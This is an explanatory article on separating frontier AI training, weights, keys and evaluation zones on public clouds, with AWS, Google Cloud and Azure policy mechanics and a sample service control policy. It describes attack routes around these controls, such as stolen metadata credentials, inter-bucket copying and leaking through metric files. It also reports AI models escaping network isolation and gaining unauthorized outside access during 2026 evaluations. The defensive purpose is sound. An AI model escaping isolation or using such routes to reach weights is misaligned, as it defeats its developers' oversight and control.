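# Separating frontier AI training environments on public cloud: accounts, organization policies and virtual networks

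## What a rented training cluster is made of, and who can reach it

A training cluster is a large group of computers, fitted with graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, that work together for weeks or months to train one AI model. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent for every thousand tokens (fragments of words) that such a model processes.

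A company that rents machines from a public cloud separates one activity from another with settings: cloud accounts, organization-wide policies, and virtual networks. The provider owns the rooms and cables, so the company cannot put the machines that hold the weights in a locked room and leave out the cable to the office, as it could in its own data center.

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, and the younger ones mostly rent their computing power. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for their own data centers, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on others, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Anthropic named its suppliers in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 ahead of a stock market listing. It agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by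 April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), using figures from an earlier draft, adds commitments of $111.1 billion to Google and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, both through 2033. Some suppliers are much smaller, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, describes a six-year contract with one called Volta that had only just launched.

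OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's research clusters, which ran on Microsoft's Azure. The post is more than two years old and covers no other cloud, so it is a guide to the design rather than a current list of suppliers. A developer with several cloud suppliers has to build its boundaries separately on each one, since a policy written on Amazon's cloud has no effect on Google's.

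### Accounts, roles and networks

The basic container is the cloud account. It holds the machines, storage, keys and other things a customer creates, along with the identities that can use them and the policies that set what each identity may do. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls the account the foundational security boundary in its cloud. The nearest equivalent is the project on Google Cloud and the subscription on Azure. Large customers run many accounts and group them in a tree called an organization, which lets central administrators create accounts, control access to them and audit them.

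Customers run all of this through the control plane, the provider's programming interfaces. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* lists what Amazon's software does when an engineer requests a virtual machine through one of these interfaces: it finds a physical host with room, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds the firewall rules. Amazon uses the term narrowly, counting the creation of a storage bucket as control plane but the reading of a file from it as data plane, the part of a service that does its main work. That distinction is less useful for guarding weights, because both requests go to the provider's interfaces and both depend on a credential. Here, "control plane" covers both, but not the traffic that machines send one another.

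The credential usually comes from a role, a cloud identity that a person or program takes on for a limited time. The role's trust policy defines who may take it on, and its permission policies define what the holder may then do. Taking on an AWS role yields temporary credentials, three strings of text (an access key, a secret key and a session token) that the holder uses to sign requests.

Programs on a rented machine also need credentials, and developers should not have to paste them into the code. The provider therefore runs a metadata service, a small web server that each machine can reach at a fixed local address. A program can request the credentials of the role attached to its machine from this service. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that Amazon rotates these credentials automatically and makes new ones available at least five minutes before the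 old ones expire. By default, any program on the machine that can reach the address can request the credentials. AWS warns about web proxies, page validators and some XML processors because they fetch addresses on a user's behalf, so an outsider who gets one of them to fetch the metadata address may receive the machine's credentials. The newer version of the service requires the caller to obtain a session token first, using a type of request that a simple page-fetcher does not normally send.

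The machines sit in a virtual network, a private range of addresses that belongs to one customer. The customer divides it into subnets, which are smaller blocks of addresses. Routes determine where packets can go, for example to another subnet, the company's office or the internet. A subnet without a route to the internet cannot send packets there. Firewall rules determine which connections a machine may open or accept.

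Object storage and encryption keys also matter for weights. Object storage keeps files in named containers called buckets and usually holds large training datasets. Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* describes OpenAI using Azure's object storage for its data and training pipelines. A bucket is part of a service that the provider runs, not a disk inside one of the customer's machines, and it has no address in the customer's virtual network unless the customer arranges one. The provider's key service typically holds the encryption key, which has its own list of identities that may use it.

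### One training job, step by step

A researcher who wants to train a model on AWS signs in through her company's login system, takes on a role that allows her to submit jobs, and sends the job to a scheduler such as Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns work to machines. Her role and the scheduler's access rules determine what she can do at this step. Her laptop typically connects to the cluster's virtual network through an encrypted tunnel (a VPN). OpenAI's 2024 design follows the same pattern on Azure, but adds a check that limits each workload's privileges and network access before it starts.

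After the scheduler places the job on its machines, the job requests credentials from the metadata service. It receives them because the training role's trust policy allows Amazon's virtual machine service to assume the role. The request goes to the local address and never crosses the virtual network.

The job then reads its data, signing each request with the temporary credentials. The storage service checks that the training role may read objects in that bucket. If the developer has encrypted the data with its own key, the role also needs permission to use that key. The packets must leave the virtual network to reach the storage service, either through the service's public address or through a private endpoint, an address inside the virtual network that leads to the service without crossing the public internet. OpenAI uses private endpoints extensively and blocks all other outbound traffic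 except to destinations on an approved list.

During training, the machines exchange partial results at every step. This requires no cloud permission. Only routes and firewall rules control which machines can reach each other, so an intruder's machine on the right subnet could join the exchange without holding any role, unless the training software checks who is connecting.

The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the current weights, to a bucket. The checkpoint takes the same path as the data, and the job's role needs permission to write objects and use the key. In practice the role also needs permission to read, since a job that crashes has to resume from its last checkpoint. Every machine in the run can therefore obtain a credential that gives read access to the weights.

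Researchers monitor the run by opening dashboards over the VPN, a network path into the cluster, or by reading logs through the control plane under their own roles. Testing a checkpoint requires read access to the bucket, and developers restrict that access more tightly. At OpenAI, several people must approve access to storage that holds weights, and the access expires after a set period. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) similarly recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems, and that anyone who needs it ask a coworker for temporary access and give a reason.

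When the job ends, the scheduler releases the machines. The checkpoints stay in the bucket.

### Why a network around the machines does not enclose the weights

The virtual network in this example contained the machines while they ran, but never the bucket. If an intruder copies the training role's three credential strings to a laptop elsewhere, AWS documents that they will work from there, provided the caller supplies all three. Even if the training subnet has no route to the internet, the intruder can send signed requests to the storage service's public address and download checkpoints until the credentials expire, unless the developer has added rules that tie the credentials or the bucket to particular networks. This traffic doesn't pass through the developer's network, so the network's routes and firewall rules don't apply to it.

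Copying weights from one bucket to another is harder to detect, because the provider's storage system moves the data internally and it never reaches the edge of the developer's network. An identity that can read the first bucket and write to the second can start the copy with short requests. RAND noted that frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent. That holds when a thief has to send the files out through the cluster's own network connection, but to detect a copy between buckets the developer has to check the storage service's records.

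Encryption protects stored data if someone steals the disks, but the storage service decrypts an object for any caller who may both read the object and use its key. An attacker going through the storage service therefore has only one more permission to steal or misuse. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed GPUs that would allow weights to stay encrypted until they are loaded onto the chip, which would help if an attacker compromised the host machine or its underlying storage.

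The network also depends on the control plane, because administrators use it to change routes, subnets and firewall rules. An identity with the right permissions can therefore open a closed network from outside it. OpenAI treats network access and permissions as separate layers. It connects weights storage to its environment by private link and still requires a login and a permission from Azure for each access. In its post, OpenAI claims only that the link reduces exposure to the internet, which is about as much as a network path can do without further rules on the storage.

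### The zones a developer wants apart

*SRA building blocks*, part of AWS's general advice to customers, recommends separate accounts for production, development and testing, and for data of different classifications. AWS's *Basic organization* adds accounts for security tools and a set of disconnected sandboxes for experiments. An AI developer has more kinds of work to keep apart, and its model weights pass through several of them.

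| Zone | What happens there | Why it should stand apart |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff write code and run small experiments | Many people with broad access, and software that changes daily |
| Data processing | Programs collect and clean training data | They open files from the internet, some of them hostile |
| Training | Large runs produce new weights | Its machines hold weights in memory and a role that reads checkpoints |
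| Weights | Buckets keep checkpoints and finished models | It contains what a thief most wants |
| Evaluation of untrusted code | Models write programs and run them in tests | Nobody has reviewed the code before it runs |
| Customer service | Servers answer paying users' requests | It faces the public and needs the weights all day |
| Logging | Central storage keeps records of activity | An intruder would want to erase them |

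Complete isolation is impractical because, as RAND pointed out, a commercial model has to be available to customers online around the clock. Training also has to pass its output to the weights zone, and evaluators need working copies of the model. Each of these handovers is a bridge, a permission or link through which one zone can read or affect another, and the developer has to keep it narrow. People add more bridges for convenience. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI data centers, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own laptops, where no cloud boundary applies.

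Most recent attention has gone to the evaluation zone. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it now requires stronger sandboxes, or sealed-off execution environments, for any workload that runs model-written code and for ordinary software that a model's output might compromise. The company also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced permanent privileges and redesigned its network controls so that one compromised workload should not give access to the internet or other internal networks.

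### Who might try to reach the weights

An outside intruder must first obtain a credential or a foothold on a machine, for instance by tricking an employee or exploiting an exposed service. Such intruders range from amateurs to state agencies. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, classify defenses by the strength of attacker each level should stop.

An insider already has a working login. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic's prospectus mentions people who might seek a job under a false identity to get at its information, and employees whom outsiders pressure into sharing it. Requiring a second person's approval mainly defends against insiders. Separate accounts also help by limiting what any one login can access.

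Another customer of the same cloud may have machines on the same physical hardware. The developer's accounts and networks don't protect against a flaw in tenant isolation, the provider's separation between customers. Fewer customers share a dedicated site, such as Amazon's Rainier campus, which Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes as reserved for training and running Anthropic's models. The control plane that manages such a site may still serve other customers.

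The provider's staff operate the hardware and software beneath every boundary the customer sets up. The provider may also have mixed interests. Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and sell models that compete with it. Observer reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that such overlapping roles can create incentives not fully aligned with its own.

The newest attacker on the list is an AI agent in the cluster, a model that can execute commands as part of its training or testing. Thiergart argued in 2025 that developers should treat their models as a new type of insider threat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a security evaluation. Such an agent needs no stolen password to begin, because it already runs on a machine inside the virtual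 network. If nobody has blocked the metadata service, it can request credentials for that machine's role like any other program.

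## Cloud accounts and projects as boundaries around model weights

An intruder or a misbehaving model that takes credentials from a training machine gets only the permissions of that machine's role. Whether those permissions give access to the weights depends partly on whether the weights are in the same cloud account. The provider checks each request to its interfaces against the customer's policies, and the account boundary determines which policies apply and who can edit them. The boundary does not affect traffic between machines, and the provider does not inspect the contents of permitted requests.

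### How AWS checks a request

Two main kinds of policy grant access on AWS. An identity policy attaches to a user or role and lists what that identity may do. A resource policy attaches to a resource, such as a bucket, and lists who may use it. According to AWS (2025), requests are refused by default, except those from the root user, the login with full access to an account. A policy must explicitly allow any other request, and a single explicit deny overrides every allow.

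Within one AWS account, an allow in either an identity policy or a bucket policy is usually enough to grant access to a bucket. If a researcher's role has an identity policy that allows her to read all buckets, she can read the checkpoint bucket even if its bucket policy doesn't mention her. A bucket policy that names her role would also let her in, even if her identity policy doesn't grant access. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the result as the union of the two sets of permissions.

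When a request crosses accounts, AWS evaluates it in both the caller's account and the resource's account, and both must allow it. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of Carlos, a developer whose own account lets him do anything with the files in a production bucket that belongs to another account. He can read and write the files but not delete them, because the bucket's policy allows only reading and writing. Similarly, whatever identity policies an administrator of the research account writes, her requests for model weights will fail unless someone with authority in the weights account has granted the research account access.

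Even within one account, AWS requires explicit permission in the resource's own policy for roles and encryption keys. A role's trust policy must allow whoever takes on the role, and a key's policy must allow whoever uses the key. According to AWS, identity policies have no effect on a key unless its key policy lets them, and neither the root user nor the key's creator has any automatic right to it. The default key policy includes a statement that lets identity policies apply, which gives the account's administrators control of the key. A developer can remove that statement, but AWS warns that if a key policy names only one user and somebody deletes that user, the customer has to ask AWS Support to regain control of the key.

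Policies in the weights account can name either a whole outside account or one role in it. If a key policy names the whole account, that account's administrators choose who gets the access, as AWS's *Creating a key policy* explains. Naming one role is narrower and prevents many mistakes, but it protects less well against a hostile administrator, who can usually rewrite the role's trust policy and assume the role. Either way, granting access means trusting the other account's administrators with it.

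### Inherited permissions on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud arranges a customer's resources in a tree, with the organization at the top, then folders, projects and individual resources. Administrators can grant roles at any level, and everything below inherits them. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* calls the project a trust boundary within a company, but the permissions on a bucket combine the grants made on it with those made anywhere above it. The owner of an isolated weights project therefore can't cancel an inherited grant by leaving it out of the project's own policy.

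If a developer saves work by giving a data search tool permission to read stored files across the whole organization, the tool can also read the weights. Similarly, Google's own example of good practice gives a security administrator the network role at the organization level so that one person can manage every project's networks, which in an AI company would include those of the weights project.

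Google offers two ways to block such grants. A deny policy overrides allow policies, and Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot policies* notes that a deny policy set on the organization applies even where a project allows the action. A principal access boundary limits which resources a given set of identities can reach at all. Both depend on who may edit them, since an organization-level administrator with that right could remove the deny policy and then use the inherited grant.

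Azure has a similar tree, with management groups above subscriptions. Microsoft's *Understand scope for Azure RBAC* states that role assignments on a management group apply to the subscriptions within it. Assignments add up, as on Google Cloud, and Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* states that they also pass through nested groups. If somebody adds the research team's group to a platform group that has a role on the weights subscription, every researcher gets that role, even though nobody changed the subscription itself.

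Azure separates permission to manage a storage account from permission to read its contents, but this does little to stop anyone who can assign roles. According to Microsoft's *Steps to assign an Azure role*, privileged administrators can make themselves Owner. *Azure Authorization*, from the practitioner's blog Journey of the Geek, explains that the right to assign roles covers any role by default, at the level where the right is held and every level below it. An administrator with that right high in the resource hierarchy could therefore give themselves a role that can read the weights.

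AWS has no inherited grants of this kind. Guardrails set above an account can only limit what happens inside it, although the organization's management account has other ways to gain access. Companies can still recreate the Google and Azure problem, for instance by creating the same platform administrator role in every account and letting one team assume it everywhere.

### Where to put the weights

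A small developer may keep everything in one account and separate the zones with roles, bucket policies and virtual networks. AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* describes a careful version in which one administrator role manages the bucket, another manages the encryption key, and a third can use both but manage neither. If the storage team lets the wrong person into the bucket, that person still can't decrypt the files.

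AWS's example happens to show why it helps to require separate permission to use the encryption key. The rule meant to keep the storage administrator away from the files names the bucket but omits the ending that covers the files inside it, so it doesn't block access to them. The administrator still can't read the encrypted files, because that role has no permission to use the key.

The exercise, however, begins with an administrator who has broad rights over users, roles and keys. An attacker who takes over that identity can change the trust policy of the role that reads the weights and then assume that role. If the research zone's administrator has such rights, she can reach everything in the account.

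A permissions boundary, which caps what a role or user may do, leaves some gaps. Within one account, a bucket policy can grant access directly to a user or to a live role session, and AWS states that the boundary blocks such a grant only if it explicitly denies the action.

**Several accounts in one organization.** If the weights have their own account, a compromised administrator of the research account controls the research machines, data, code and roles, and can use any permission that other accounts have granted to research. On Google Cloud and Azure, the administrator's access is limited to this only if their role was granted on the research project or subscription, not at a higher level.

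If account boundaries block direct access to the weights, an attacker's best route may be through the code. Training machines run programs that researchers wrote, under a role that can read checkpoints. If the attacker can plant a program that the training account accepts, it runs with that role's permissions and passes every policy check. Whatever crosses an account boundary therefore needs to be reviewed. OpenAI required approval from several people before anyone could merge code into the branch from which it deployed infrastructure, and it restricted who could start the related build systems.

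A compromised organization administrator is a greater danger, because they can often change the guardrails and grant roles in every account.

If the weights are kept in a separate cloud organization, the research organization's top administrators inherit no permissions over the weights and have no control over the guardrails around them. A compromised research administrator can then reach only what the weights organization has explicitly granted, plus anything the administrator can affect through code and data.

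The separation is weaker if both organizations use the same login system, because someone who can reset passwords or add people to groups there can sign in to the weights organization as one of its staff. A developer that wants the full benefit needs separate administrator logins, preferably used by different people. It also has to run two sets of guardrails, logs and emergency procedures. A company with a few dozen infrastructure engineers might not have enough time to maintain both sets well, in which case the simpler design would be safer.

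### A layout with six accounts

The following layout uses six accounts in one AWS organization. The research account holds staff machines, datasets and code. The training account runs the clusters, and the evaluation account tests finished checkpoints. The weights account holds buckets and a small release program. The keys account holds only encryption keys, and the logs account stores activity records.

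| Caller | Account it reaches | What the developer permits |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training | Submit jobs to the scheduler and read progress measurements |
| Training | Research | Read datasets and reviewed program files |
| Training | Weights | Write checkpoints and read back those of the same run |
| Training | Keys | Encrypt and decrypt with the training key |
| Weights (release program) | Keys | Decrypt with the training key and encrypt with the release key, after two people approve |
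| Evaluation | Weights | Read released checkpoints |
| Evaluation | Keys | Decrypt with the release key |
| Research | Evaluation | Read test results |
| All except logs | Logs | Add records, without reading or deleting any |

No policy permits any other access between accounts. The research account has no access to the weights or keys accounts, and the evaluation account can't read a checkpoint from a run in progress. A service for paying customers would need its own account with the same kind of read access as the evaluation account.

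A training job has to read and write weights, so an attacker who steals its role can do the same. Giving each run its own role, limited to that run's folder, limits the loss to one model. The role's permissions on the encryption key can't be limited to encrypting, because software uploads large files in parts. The AWS re:Post support article *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3* explains that the role needs permission to decrypt those parts before the storage service can assemble them.

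A malicious job could also leak the weights by hiding pieces of them in the progress measurement files that research is allowed to read. If those files were capped at one gigabyte a day, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 2,000 days.

The developer keeps the keys in a separate account from the weights because an administrator of the weights account could otherwise give an outsider both the files and the means to read them. With this separation, an outsider also needs permission from the keys account, so a mistake or theft in the weights account exposes only encrypted files, provided that no one person can run the release program alone. The developer has to create these keys itself because customers can't edit the policies on keys that AWS manages, and so can't share those keys across accounts.

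AWS also limits one account's use of another's keys to a fixed list of operations, and AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key* (2026) explains that permissions for anything else have no effect. Changing the key policy is not on the list, so an administrator of the weights account can't rewrite it even if someone grants that permission by accident. AWS logs each use of a key from another account in both accounts, so if an intruder tampers with the training account's logs, the keys account still has its own record.

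Administrators of the keys account can cut off every reader of the weights at once, which is useful in an emergency. An attacker who controls the account could do the same, but couldn't read the weights without access to the buckets. The account should therefore have few administrators, and none of them should also administer the weights.

This arrangement works because AWS checks each caller's permission for the key as well as the file. On Google Cloud and Azure, the storage service normally holds the permission to use the customer's key, and it decrypts files for anyone with permission to read them. Keeping the keys in a separate project there still lets the developer cut off access by disabling the key, but it doesn't add a second check on each reader.

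### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's 2024 post describes a set of research environments for developing and protecting frontier models, but it doesn't give the number of subscriptions or specify what may pass between them. It gives more detail on approvals, which go through AccessManager, a service OpenAI built to send each access request to the approvers named in a policy. Staff who can't find the right role tend to ask for a broad one, so OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles, which a person still checked.

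The post also allowed for exceptions, which OpenAI called vital in some cases, with other controls to compensate. This is realistic, but exceptions are also where the separation between accounts is most likely to weaken over time, because each one adds a connection that somebody has to remember to remove.

In 2023 Anthropic recommended two-person approval for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. In May 2025 it adopted its ASL-3 security standard, which is aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights. Its longer report on the standard also lists limits on outbound bandwidth. Like the cap on measurement files described above, these limits rely on the weights being large.

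The account boundary limits what a login can reach, and a two-person approval rule limits how long a login keeps that access and stops one person from getting it alone. Neither helps much if an attacker takes over a training job that legitimately holds the weights.

Both companies tightened their environments in 2026. After its models got past their network isolation during the July evaluation, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one by one. It set its strictest requirements for work on Astra, a new model it believed might have critical hacking ability, and listed stronger weight protection and encryption among the measures.

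Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security hardening effort that began in early April. Most of the work came before Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during evaluations. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights. Its clusters now block outbound traffic by default, and its internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. It also retired shared internal services. This change matters as much to separation as a new account would, because a service that research and training both use connects them even if they run in separate accounts.

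In a May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, a stronger form of separation, were feasible within one to two years. By October 19 it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its work, but had postponed the matching physical controls. It planned to run some of its models for users in isolated environments in the near future.

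All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions of their security, and neither has published a full layout of its cloud accounts. The posts are good evidence of which controls the developers consider worthwhile, but weak evidence of how well those controls would stop an intruder.

### What the separation costs

Developers reserve GPUs months or years ahead, and a reservation belongs to the cloud account that bought it. If training, research and evaluation have separate accounts with their own reservations, GPUs may sit idle in one account while jobs queue in another. A large run also needs machines close together on a fast network, so spare machines scattered across several reservations are of little use.

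AWS lets the owner of an on-demand capacity reservation share it with other accounts, and Google Cloud lets projects in the same organization share one. A capacity account could therefore hold the GPU reservation while the training and evaluation accounts take turns using it. An intruder in the capacity account could cancel the reservation and disrupt a run, but couldn't log in to the machines, because they belong to the account that started them. On Google Cloud, a separate organization for weights would need its own reservation for any GPUs it uses for its own work.

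A training job can write straight into a bucket in another account, so an account boundary doesn't by itself require more copying. The extra copies come from steps such as release, when the developer re-encrypts a checkpoint under a different key, and from moves between regions or clouds. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. The training software commonly also keeps two running averages per weight, at four bytes each, so a checkpoint from which the run can resume takes about ten terabytes. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 100 gigabits per second and a little over two hours at 10. Evaluators need only the two terabytes of weights, so removing the running averages before release saves time and exposes less.

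The larger burden is probably on people's time. Researchers wait for approvals, lose access halfway through a task and can't quickly inspect a checkpoint that behaves oddly. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its 2026 changes, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run on August 28, after setting higher security requirements for it.

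Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. This effort covered much more than account separation, so it doesn't show how much work separation alone requires. It does suggest that setting account boundaries takes less work early, before hundreds of programs depend on shared access.

### GPU specialists and weights in several clouds

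Providers that specialize in renting out GPUs often supply whole machines or a ready-made Kubernetes cluster, and their permission systems tend to be simpler than those of the large clouds. A customer may get a list of users and a few access levels, with no organization tree, guardrails or key policies, in which case the six-account layout can't be built.

The developer can instead treat everything at that provider as one training zone and keep the weights, keys and logs accounts on a large cloud. Jobs on the rented machines read and write checkpoints over the connection between the two providers. If the rented cluster can issue signed proof of a job's identity, the large cloud can exchange it for temporary credentials. Otherwise the developer has to store a long-lived key on the machines, and anyone who copies it can use it from elsewhere until somebody revokes it.

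Evaluation of untrusted code should run in a different cluster, since one Kubernetes administrator can usually reach every job in a cluster. A separate customer account with the provider, with its own logins, is a reasonable substitute for a second cloud account. Long runs will still save some checkpoints on the provider's own disks for speed. The developer can encrypt those files before writing them, but the machine needs the key to do so, and the provider's staff may control the machine. Customers who rent bare machines also take on work that a large cloud would do for them. In October 2026 Anthropic added a platform security goal to its roadmap and said the goal mattered more as its own data centers and bare-metal deployments grew.

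Keeping a model's weights in several clouds gives a thief more places to try. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer's weight security is at most as good as that of its compute providers, and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own security policy. The conclusion about Anthropic depends on which attackers the policy covers and on how well each provider would resist them, which outsiders can't easily check. The limit on a developer's security holds for any model whose unencrypted weights run on a provider's machines. If four providers each had an independent 2 percent chance of losing a model in a given year, the chance of at least one losing it would be nearly 8 percent.

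A developer can lower that figure by sending each provider only the models it needs. OpenAI plans a version of this approach for data centers in partner countries, where it reviews models before deployment because some may be too risky for certain environments. Early checkpoints and unreleased models could stay with one provider, while the others receive only finished models that customers already use.

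Each copy of the weights should also have its own encryption key, held in the same cloud, so that the developer can shut off one provider without stopping work at the others. A single account for all the keys would be easier to monitor, but an outage there would stop work everywhere. The login system is harder to divide, because staff want one account for all clouds. An attacker who takes over a shared login system can sign in to every provider, even if the developer has separated the accounts at each one.

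## What organization policies can and cannot enforce

A separate account keeps research administrators away from the weights, but the weights account has its own administrators. One of them could add an outside company to the bucket policy, connect the account's network to another network, or switch off the logs that would record either change. A developer can forbid such changes with an organization guardrail, a policy that central administrators set above the account and nobody inside it can edit.

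A guardrail limits the permissions that other policies can grant but grants none itself. On AWS, a service control policy (SCP) sets the maximum permissions for the users and roles in an account, according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*. Even if an SCP allows every storage action, a new role can't read a file until another policy grants it permission. If the SCP denies reading, the role can't read files even with full administrator permissions.

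A resource control policy (RCP) limits how an account's resources can be used. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* explains that an RCP applies to whoever tries to use those resources, including callers outside the organization.

Customers attach both kinds of policy to the organization's tree of accounts. AWS calls the top of the tree the root, which is unrelated to the root user. Below it are organizational units (OUs), folders that hold accounts and other OUs. A policy attached to the root or an OU applies to every member account below it. Neither kind of policy restricts the management account, which owns the organization and is not a member account.

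### How AWS combines the policies

Suppose the release program in the weights account asks to read a checkpoint from a bucket in the same account. AWS checks the request in this order:

1. It looks for a deny that matches the request in any policy that applies, including SCPs, RCPs, the bucket policy and the role's own policies. One match is enough to refuse the request.
2. It looks for an allow in the RCPs. It always finds one, because AWS attaches a policy that allows everything at each level of the tree, and customers can't detach it. An RCP therefore works only through its denies.
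3. It looks for an allow in the SCPs. As AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains, there must be one at every level, from the top of the tree through each OU to the account itself.
4. It looks for an allow in the bucket policy or in the role's identity policies. Within one account, either is usually enough.
5. It checks any permissions boundary on the role and any extra policy attached to the session, which can narrow the result further.

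Leaving out the last step, and with ∩ for "both must allow" and ∪ for "either may allow", the rule for most requests within one account is:

RCP ∩ SCP ∩ (identity policy ∪ resource policy)

For a request between accounts, both sides must grant access, so the union becomes an intersection:

RCP ∩ SCP ∩ identity policy ∩ resource policy

The SCPs in the second formula come from the caller's account, and the RCPs come from the account that owns the bucket. If a job in the training account reads a checkpoint in the weights account, an SCP on the weights account doesn't restrict the read, so the developer has to attach the SCP to the training account.

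SCPs also limit access that a bucket policy grants outside a permissions boundary, because AWS checks SCPs before the bucket policy.

When a customer turns SCPs on, AWS attaches a policy called FullAWSAccess at every level, which supplies the allow in step 3. Most customers keep it and add denies for what they want to forbid. Customers can instead replace it with a list of permitted services, which blocks everything else, including services that AWS launches later. Towards the Cloud, a consultant's guide to AWS, recommends denies for most organizations, because with a permitted list a team needs a policy change for every new service it wants to use.

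### A guardrail for the weights account

The following SCP reserves several dangerous changes for one deployment role, here called weights-deploy. The account number is a placeholder.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyDeploymentRole",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "s3:PutBucketPolicy",
        "s3:DeleteBucketPolicy",
        "ec2:CreateVpcPeeringConnection",
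        "ec2:AcceptVpcPeeringConnection",
        "ec2:CreateTransitGatewayVpcAttachment",
        "ec2:AttachInternetGateway",
        "cloudtrail:StopLogging",
        "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail",
        "cloudtrail:UpdateTrail",
        "cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors",
        "organizations:LeaveOrganization"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnNotLike": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/weights-deploy"
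        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ProtectDeploymentRole",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "iam:*",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/weights-deploy"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement denies eleven actions to every identity in the account except the weights-deploy role. Two change bucket policies, four connect the account's networks to others or to the internet, and four interfere with CloudTrail, the AWS service that records activity in an account. The last removes the account from the organization, which would free it from every guardrail. Routine deployments never need that action, so a stricter version would deny it to the deployment role as well.

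The second statement protects the exception by stopping administrators from rewriting the deployment role's trust policy, which would let them assume the role and make any of the forbidden changes. AWS's *SCP syntax* gives a similar example that denies ten named actions on an administrative role. That list omits creating the role and passing it to a machine, which are two more ways to misuse the exception, so the version here denies every identity-service action on the role. Nobody in the account can then modify the role until the developer lifts the SCP.

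The deployment process behind the exception also has to be narrow, because if one engineer can run any code through the pipeline, she effectively has the exempt role. The prebuilt guardrails in Control Tower, Amazon's tool for setting up organizations, have their own exception. The bucket-logging control in AWS's *Elective controls with preventive behavior* exempts AWSControlTowerExecution, the role Control Tower uses to manage member accounts. A developer who copies this pattern has to guard that role too.

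This SCP blocks only the actions it lists, so it doesn't prevent an administrator from setting up replication, in which the storage service automatically copies new files to another bucket, or from adding a VPN connection. The weights account needs few services, so the developer could replace FullAWSAccess on it with a short allow list. If that list omits EC2, the service that covers virtual machines and virtual networks, nobody in the account can create a network link. The denies should stay in place, because the allow list has no effect if somebody reattaches FullAWSAccess alongside it.

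AWS offers declarative policies for some settings, which fix how a service behaves. AWS states that it maintains a declared virtual machine or network setting even when the service adds new features or interfaces. A developer can use a declarative policy to block internet traffic to and from its virtual networks, regardless of what an administrator requests. This block does not cover private links between networks, which the service control policy (SCP) must still restrict.

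### Six actors against the guardrail

The matching RCP would block any storage request to the weights account from an identity outside the organization, except requests from AWS services acting on the developer's behalf. The table shows how each policy affects six actors.

| Actor | What they attempt | SCP | Matching RCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator in the weights account | Add an outside account to the bucket policy | Stops the change | Allows the change but stops the outsider from reading |
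| Root user of the weights account | The same change | Stops the change | Allows the change but stops the outsider from reading |
| Administrator in the management account | Remove the guardrails, then enter the weights account | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Outside identity that the bucket policy already allows | Read a checkpoint | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| Service-linked role | Act in the account for an AWS service | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
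| Training job with permission to read checkpoints | Read a checkpoint and leak it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

The SCP's explicit deny overrides the account administrator's permissions, but it doesn't cover reading the weights. In the six-account layout, the separate keys account prevents the administrator from reading them. The developer could also add a third statement to the SCP that denies file reads in the weights account to everyone except the release program.

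SCPs also apply to the root user. AWS lists a few root user tasks that SCPs can't restrict, such as signing up for the Enterprise support plan and setting the domain name that an address resolves to, but none of them gives access to the weights.

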